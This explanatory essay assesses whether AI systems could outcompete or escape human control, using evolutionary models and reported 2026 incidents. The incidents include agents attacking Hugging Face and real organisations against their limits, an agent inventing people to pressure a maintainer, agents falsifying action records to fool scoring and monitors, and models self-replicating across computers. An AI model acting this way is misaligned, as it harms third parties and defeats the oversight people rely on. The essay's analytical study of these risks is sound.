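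Alignment also disappears if machines become too good at restoring themselves. With perfect targeting and a failure in one generation out of 20, it disappears when machines' capacity to restore themselves reaches about 53 per cent of what people offer. With a failure in one generation out of 50, the threshold is about 20 per cent. Machines could therefore stop helping people well before they became independent.

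Lo and Zhao describe several ways of crossing these thresholds. A lineage might put resources into its own backup systems instead of helping people. Once backups gave more protection for the same resources, selection would abruptly favor them and alignment would fall to zero. Growth could have a similar effect, because a fixed number of human engineers would have less time for each machine as machines multiplied.

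People might also stop checking which machines deserve help. Checking takes effort and benefits everyone, so people who leave it to others do better. In the model, the habit of checking is heritable and can therefore die out, unless those who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough other people check too. This is one of the model's less convincing parts, since societies routinely pay for inspectors, such as food safety inspectors, through taxes.

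A more hopeful result concerns rewards in normal times. If people also give extra computing power or money to the machines they judge to be aligned, selection favours full alignment when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

where B is the reward as a fraction of a unit's normal output. At an accuracy of 90 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent would cover a 10 per cent cost. This closely resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with accurate targeting in place of kinship. Hendrycks was right that people and machines share no genes, but people could make up for it by rewarding the right machines. Companies already earn money from useful systems, so this part of the model is closer to today's market than restoration after a disaster is. But buyers reward what pleases them, and as GPT-4o's flattery showed, that is not always what benefits them.

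Punishment is harder to get right. Lo and Zhao suppose that people misjudge one machine in ten and reduce the number of copies of any machine they judge to be self-directed. Honest compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of the copies. If the penalty is smaller, a machine does better to be self-directed and accept the punishment, and if it is larger, a machine does better to spend resources on looking aligned, because that also prevents it from being punished by mistake.

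### How much help humans would need

Selection may favour some alignment, but not enough to keep humans alive. In the model, aligned machines make the human population grow and self-directed ones make it shrink. If a self-directed machine does half as much harm as an aligned one does good, at least a third of the machines must be aligned to avoid net harm. In the earlier example, 74 per cent accuracy is enough to sustain some alignment, but the aligned share reaches a third only at about 87 per cent accuracy. At 80 per cent accuracy, the aligned share would settle at about 18 per cent, and the human population would shrink as machines became more numerous.

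Lo and Zhao prove that machines cannot drive the human population to zero if they cannot restore themselves at all and the harm they can do has an upper limit. As people become scarcer, they restore fewer machines after each failure, so the number of machines falls and people can recover. In one simulation, humans declined, the machines collapsed, humans recovered, and then the machines began to multiply again. The proof sets no minimum for the human population, so it allows catastrophic losses.

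Machines that could restore themselves would not have this weakness. If they could also outgrow people without human help, the outcome could depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but different random failures. In 52 per cent of them, alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations. In one successful run, five failures hit the machines during the first human generation. In another run, with only one failure in that time, the machines grew faster and humans declined towards extinction. Early setbacks for machines can give people time to become useful enough to encourage alignment, because a growing human population can restore more machines.

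Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values for complete dependence and no normal-time rewards. Selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4 per cent of them. The figure rose to 36.4 per cent when people added a reward of 20 per cent of normal output, and to 99.7 per cent when Lo and Zhao instead chose more favourable ranges for failures, targeting, costs and the alignment humans need. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities of coexistence, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved. The frequency of failures is especially uncertain.

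Lo and Zhao usually assume that machines quickly reach the behaviour that selection favours. In their tests, this took 12 to 45 human generations, by which time people would probably have changed the rules. They also assume that units in a lineage act independently, so some can help people while others don't. If all the units acted together, selection would usually favour either full alignment or none. In the first example, with perfect targeting, full alignment would win only while machines' restoration capacity stayed below about 16 per cent of people's. Lo and Zhao also acknowledge that they assume machines' effects on human births and deaths rather than deriving them from a model of the economy. They add that capable systems might anticipate selection or influence the people who evaluate them.

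### Butler's conjecture

Butler expected machines to be kind because they would depend on people as people depend on "the lower animals". Lo and Zhao found that dependence alone would not be enough.

Butler's comparison with animals illustrates the difficulty. People depend on chickens for much of their food, and farmers kill more than 70 billion of them a year, most raised in crowded industrial sheds. This dependence has made chickens the most numerous birds on Earth without giving them good lives. A hen cannot choose to lay more eggs for a kind farmer or none for a cruel one, so farmers who spend money on her welfare gain an advantage only if customers pay extra for it.

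People are better off than hens as long as they can identify the machines that help them and support only those. Butler was therefore partly right. Machines' complete dependence on people gives people some protection against extinction, but kind treatment also requires that people can reward it. Both protections weaken as machines learn to maintain themselves.

### Whether parasites spare their hosts

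Boudry remarks that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, which suggests another reason why machines that depend on people might spare them. Biologists once believed that parasites generally evolve to be harmless, but they now think whether this happens depends on how the parasite spreads.

The number of new infections from one host is roughly the number it causes per day multiplied by the number of days the infection lasts. A virus that infects two animals a day and kills its host in eight days causes 16 infections. A milder one that infects one animal a day but lasts 25 days causes 25, so selection favours it. This doesn't hold if the parasite can spread without a living host. Anthrax kills cattle quickly, and its spores can then survive in the soil for decades.

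The myxoma virus is the best-known case of a parasite becoming milder, but it gives little reason for comfort because even the milder strains killed most of the rabbits they infected. Australian scientists released the virus in 1950 to control rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years, strains that killed 70 to 95 per cent were more common, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and mosquitoes had more time to pick up the virus.

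A lineage that originates in its host can still harm it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers that began in one animal's cells and became independent lineages that spread to others. One has infected dogs for thousands of years and seldom kills them. Another, which Tasmanian devils pass on by biting each other, has reduced their numbers by roughly two-thirds or more since the 1990s. The fact that humans built AI would not by itself make an uncontrolled AI lineage less harmful to them.

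Selection for mildness also works best when there are many separate hosts. A mild virus outlives a deadly one because its rabbit survives. If several strains infect the same rabbit, a mild strain gains much less from being mild, since another may kill the rabbit anyway. Machines that depended on humanity as a whole would all share one host. A lineage that used less land or energy would leave more for its rivals, and general help is unprofitable in Lo and Zhao's model for the same reason. Their result about dependent machines doesn't rely on restraint, because the machines decline only after they have harmed the people who restore them.

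The comparison is more encouraging for smaller hosts, such as companies. If an AI system runs only inside one company and ruins it, the system may disappear while a rival's system survives. Selection could then favour systems that keep their own companies healthy, although a healthy company can still harm everyone outside it.

### Merging into one evolutionary unit

Partners' interests align most closely when they can reproduce only together. The best-known biological case is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria. One of them entered another microbe, and the descendants of the two merged into the complex cells that make up all animals and plants. Biologists call this a major transition in individuality, in which organisms that once reproduced separately become parts of a new organism that natural selection acts on as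 a whole.

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg argued in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to such a transition. Dependence alone would not be enough, because combinations of people and AI would also have to meet Lewontin's three conditions. The combinations would have to differ from one another, and some would have to leave more descendants. Children would also have to inherit the interactions with AI that affected their parents' survival and reproduction, as Rainey (2023) explained in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*.

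Rainey distinguishes three routes by which AI might become part of such a unit:

- AI systems could become permanent infrastructure that affects which people have children, without reproducing themselves. This would change human evolution but would not be enough for a merger.
- AI lineages that reproduced independently could become so dependent on people, and people on them, that neither did well alone. This would most resemble the origin of the mitochondrion.
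- Every child could receive an AI system derived from those its parents used, so that families passed on a human and an AI together.

AI has begun to influence human lives in ways that might eventually matter for the first route. For example, heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports that Rainey and Hochberg point to AI's effects on how people choose partners. The inheritance route looks much further off. Rainey notes that families already pass on devices, subscriptions and data, but people change phones and chatbots every few years, and companies retire models. A parent's AI system would probably be obsolete by the time a child born today started school. Stable inheritance would need laws or customs that nobody has yet adopted.

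Businesses could change faster than families. Rainey suggests that a company might put its routines, training and decision-making into an AI system that it could copy. Each copy could recruit new people and start a similar company, and the market would favour the companies that reproduced most reliably. The companies would hire and keep people who followed the system's decisions, so employees would not have to pass on any genes. This could happen within a working lifetime, though no company is yet known to reproduce this way.

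In 2023 Rainey called some transitions of this kind "imminently realizable", but his 2026 paper describes the analysis of human-AI relations as speculative. Even if a human and an AI formed a joint evolutionary unit, they would not necessarily have a joint mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that they would need further organisation to become one thinking individual.

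Merger would make it harder for machines to thrive while humans died out, but people could lose much of their freedom. In every known transition of this kind, the parts have lost autonomy. Most cells in a human body, for example, have no chance of founding the next generation. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which directs the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, even though they created the machines.

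He and Hochberg do not regard this as settled. An idw press release on their paper says the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. A person can still leave an employer or switch off an AI assistant, whereas a mitochondrion cannot leave its cell. Laws that protect those options would make a merger less likely, because the partnership could last only as long as people kept agreeing to it.

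## Whether any route to machine dominance has been demonstrated

People can still switch off the machines they depend on. To outcompete humanity against its will, AI systems would have to overcome that, and they would need to do roughly six things:

1. Act in the real world against the instructions or limits that people set.
2. Copy themselves and keep the copies running without permission.
3. Gain money, computers or other resources and hold on to them.
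4. Improve themselves without human researchers.
5. Do without power stations and chip factories that people run.
6. Withstand attempts to remove them.

People might do some of this for the machines. Companies already copy AI systems, pay for their electricity and improve them, and in gradual disempowerment, people keep doing this while their own influence shrinks. Evidence that machines can't yet manage alone therefore has little bearing on that route. It matters most for whether machines could take over while people tried to stop them.

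### Acting against instructions

OpenAI's agents took the first step in July 2026. The company had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software, and some had impossible tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

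OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway. A few refused, and one called it "clearly unethical".

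The agents already had the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found those answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This looks like the cooperation between copies that Hendrycks expected natural selection to produce, though these agents had not evolved through competition. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks.

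OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report says the company considered it as much an alignment failure as a security failure. However, the conditions were unusual because OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that its public products have. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, it found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls reduced the rate more than a hundredfold.

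METR's findings are also limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The team did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents behind it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The oldest of the three models involved continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Another, Mythos 5, considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. The newest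 stopped when it realised that its target was real.

Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a reasonable description of a model that believed it was in a simulation, but it fits the oldest model less well. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder interpretation. It has been discussing an outside review with METR.

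The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, and it could not establish when the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

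About 8 per cent of AISI's runs went wrong in this way, compared with about one in 23,500 of those that Anthropic reviewed. The two figures count different things under different conditions, so neither measures how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", a fitting name because the agents did what they had been asked to do, but by means that nobody wanted.

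These incidents are stronger evidence than the earlier tests of self-preservation, because the targets were real and no researcher had scripted the attack. They show that agents can get past limits their developers thought secure. But in every case someone had asked the agents to break into something, and they were still trying to finish that task.

### Copying and persisting

Several groups have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. In a 2025 study by Xudong Pan and colleagues, a freely available model that already had access to a second computer copied itself there in 70 per cent of attempts. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues set a harder task, in which agents had to break into another computer, install a language model there and get it to answer questions.

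| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 |

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. It also doesn't show models copying themselves, because Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights. They installed a Chinese Qwen model instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best one succeeded in 16 of 48 runs.

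In the most striking trial, the researchers gave that model one instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a computer in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. Even so, a larger Qwen model succeeded in only 19 per cent of runs at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one try, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Air and colleagues had also told the models to replicate, so the experiment did not test whether they would choose to do so.

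The researchers built a simulator to show how fast such copies might spread. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, a doubling about every 53 minutes. At that rate there would be ten billion copies after about 29 hours, more than one for every person on Earth. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable computers, so it provides little evidence of how far real copies would spread.

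Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which ran the experiment, believes that it may soon be impossible for anyone to switch off an AI system that has escaped control, according to Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents. The experiment supports the experts' concern more directly, because a person had to give the instruction.

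Companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards but has since removed it, and that OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that does not delay a release.

### Whether the copies could evolve

A model that copies its file exactly produces no variation for natural selection to act on. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested other ways for a language model to reproduce. In one, a tiny model wrote a program that trained its successor, and random errors in the writing served as mutations. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. In another line, the models carried a set of rules for a simple game of catching falling blocks, and selection perfected those rules in 107 steps.

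Selection didn't always improve the models. When Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, a mutant that hardly trained its offspring filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the whole population died out in the next generation.

He also let small models copy their own weights with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most of these populations died out because harmful changes piled up faster than selection removed them. Twelve others independently disabled the line of code that caused mutations, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

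For a larger model, the remaining option was to train a successor from scratch. Hintze tried this with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, one of the smallest in general use. After about two days of training on a powerful chip, the successor had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. He estimated that producing 100 better-trained successors would take four and a half years on one high-end graphics card, and that they would still have only about two thirds of the parent's knowledge.

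The models that can evolve with little computing power are far too small to threaten anyone through general ability, though Hintze warns that someone could breed one to exploit a particular security flaw. Capable models can copy themselves but do not evolve by doing so. Hintze did not test whether they could evolve by copying their weights and then training the copies on texts that the copies inherit and alter. Copies with identical weights could also differ in their instructions, the only thing that varied in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets.

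This weakens the argument from natural selection for now, but a program can spread widely without evolving. People can also supply the variation by releasing a better model every few months.

### Money and computers

OpenAI's agents gained some resources during the July attack. They took over a workspace rented by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal and used it as a base. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also got into an account at another service that OpenAI did not name.

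Mythos 5 did worse when it needed money. In one of Anthropic's tests, it tried several ways to raise money for a phone number so that it could open an email account, and all of them failed. It then found a free email provider.

A copy that paid for its own computing would need a steady income. Hintze estimates that renting a suitable chip for two days costs $100 to $200, so a thousand copies with one chip each would need $50,000 to $100,000 a day. Copies could use stolen computers for free, but the owners might notice. None of the 2026 reports describes an agent that kept itself running for months, either by earning money or by using stolen computers.

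### Improving without people

AI companies' own figures suggest that machines now do much of the work of building their successors. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Staff still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

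OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

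Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported less favorable results from an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that judging what is worth finding, and whether it has been found, is harder to automate than writing code.

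Good's intelligence explosion needs more than a large share of the work. It needs each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Suppose that AI systems double in research ability in 12 months. If every later doubling took 20 per cent less time than the one before, the whole endless series would fit into

12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months

until some physical limit stopped it. If every doubling took 20 per cent more time, because the easy discoveries came first, the tenth alone would take more than five years. The companies' figures measure how much of the work machines do, and they are compatible with either course.

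### Power stations and chip factories

The evidence is weakest for the step that would make machines independent of people. Parts of industry already run with few workers. A Fanuc plant in Japan, where robots build other robots, can run unattended for weeks. Anthropic is previewing a standard that would let AI agents operate equipment in laboratories and factories. But people still supply Fanuc's robots with parts and electricity, and no group of machines has mined its own materials, made its own chips and maintained its own power supply.

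As long as that remains true, Lo and Zhao's result about dependence implies that people have some protection, because machines that ruined humanity would lose the people who restore them. This protects people better against extinction than against loss of control, because machines that could pay, deceive or threaten power station staff would not need to replace them.

### Withstanding countermeasures

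People did not catch all of the 2026 incidents while they were happening. Anthropic discovered its three only by reviewing records of past tests, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages, about seven weeks before the company began to shut the tests down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and according to Axios the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the security team blocked one route and rebuilt the server the agents had used, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

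However, they depended on OpenAI's computers to run. The attack on Hugging Face subsided on 12 July when many of their runs ended, for reasons METR could not discover. After OpenAI understood what had happened, it locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. Copies on thousands of computers with different owners would have been much harder to stop.

OpenAI estimates that the monitors it now uses, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such monitors depend on accurate records, but METR found that the agents had learned to falsify records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records it examined contained small trials of this. The falsification appears to have been aimed at the scoring program rather than at people, but the same skill would work on people too.

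The models did not try to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI avoids training models on it. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which models that were strongly penalised for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning learned to hide it and misbehaved anyway.

### The precedent of computer viruses

Boudry regards computer viruses as the closest existing thing to AI systems that have escaped control. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and some viruses alter their own code to delay that. But defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected, and after decades neither side has won permanently.

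Its history mostly supports him. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself, and in January 2003 one called Slammer at first doubled its numbers every eight and a half seconds. Within ten minutes it had infected about 75,000 machines, nearly all the vulnerable ones. But Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, and computers with the fix were immune. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers and was still on hundreds of thousands of them years later. Neither side won outright, and the damage was limited, though it could be expensive. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost companies an estimated $10 billion.

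Those programs could do only what their programmers had written into them, so once defenders had closed the flaw that Slammer used, it could not look for another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that can. It used a language model small enough to run on a single graphics chip to work out a separate attack for each computer it met. Its attempts often failed, but many copies kept trying, and removing one did not stop the rest.

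*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers released a self-copying program that uses a language model on an isolated network of 33 computers. In 15 week-long trials, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 computers, and in some trials it reached a seventh generation. It also exploited three flaws that had become public only after developers had finished training its language model. But the computers were deliberately vulnerable, and nobody was defending them. Ordinary measures such as repairing known flaws and isolating infected machines would have blocked its spread.

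Whether such a program grows or dies out depends on the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it:

R = np

Here n is the number of attempts a copy makes before its removal, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The program dies out if R stays below 1. At the 6 per cent success rate of Air and colleagues' third step, a copy would need 17 attempts to replace itself. At the 81 per cent that Claude Opus 4.6 reached, two would be more than enough. A more capable program raises both n and p. Defenders can lower p by repairing flaws and n by finding copies sooner, although incomplete removal also selects for copies that hide well.

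A language model's size makes it harder for the model to spread between computers as a worm does. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, while a language model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 billion bytes. A program that has to move a file of that size and then occupy an expensive chip is much easier to notice, and far fewer computers can run it. Defenders also have AI systems, usually with more computing power.

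Boudry thinks a rogue system could win permanently only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond. His argument therefore depends largely on the fourth step. Nobody has demonstrated that step, but the companies are spending heavily on it.

### How much a missing demonstration counts

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". Within about a day, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more atoms. Boudry reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry end their paper on evolvable AI with this story, a warning against assuming that something is impossible because nobody has done it.

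Szilard then spent five years looking for an element that would release more neutrons than it absorbed, without finding one. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there no longer seemed to be any point in maintaining the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms split. Szilard had a sensible reason to lose confidence after five years of failure, but he was mistaken, and four years later a reactor was running in Chicago.

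People remember Rutherford's remark because he was wrong, but they more easily forget warnings about things that never happened. In 1969 a scientist wrote to the journal *Nature* that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might be the most dangerous material on Earth because it could convert ordinary water into more of itself. Polywater turned out to be water with impurities. In 1986 Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that might copy themselves until they had consumed all life, a fear that became known as "grey goo". Nobody has built such a machine, and Drexler later argued that manufacturers would have no reason to make one that could replicate in the wild.

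Machine dominance resembles nuclear energy, and differs from polywater, in that some of its components have been demonstrated. Agents have broken out of their limits, and models have copied themselves. Grey goo is a closer comparison, since nobody has a reason to build an industry that can run entirely without people. But companies do have reasons to automate research, factories and power supply one at a time, so they might build most of such an industry without intending to.

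Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the missing demonstration should matter. Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent probability to the idea that a workable route to machine dominance exists. She also thinks that if it did, there would be a 40 per cent chance that somebody would have shown it by now, perhaps through a system that had supported itself for months while people tried to remove it. If there is no route, nobody can have shown one. The probability that a route exists, given that nobody has, is

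(0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.20

Her confidence should fall from 30 to about 20 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 40 per cent probability she gave to a demonstration. If she had given it 90 per cent, its absence would reduce her confidence to about 4 per cent, and if she had given it 10 per cent, her confidence would fall only to about 28 per cent.

There are good reasons to choose a low figure. Claude Opus 4 could rarely complete Air and colleagues' task in May 2025, so there has been little time to demonstrate anything longer. Responsible researchers also stop their experiments early, as Palisade did after three copies. Nobody can demonstrate the whole route in advance, because that would require an actual takeover.

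The steps that AI systems have taken are evidence that a route does exist. Suppose she thinks the escapes and replications of 2026 had an 80 per cent chance of happening by now if a route exists, and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't, since software could learn to do these things without ever being able to run a power station. If she had not already allowed for these events in her original 30 per cent, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, her probability would rise from 20 per cent to about 29, close to where it started.
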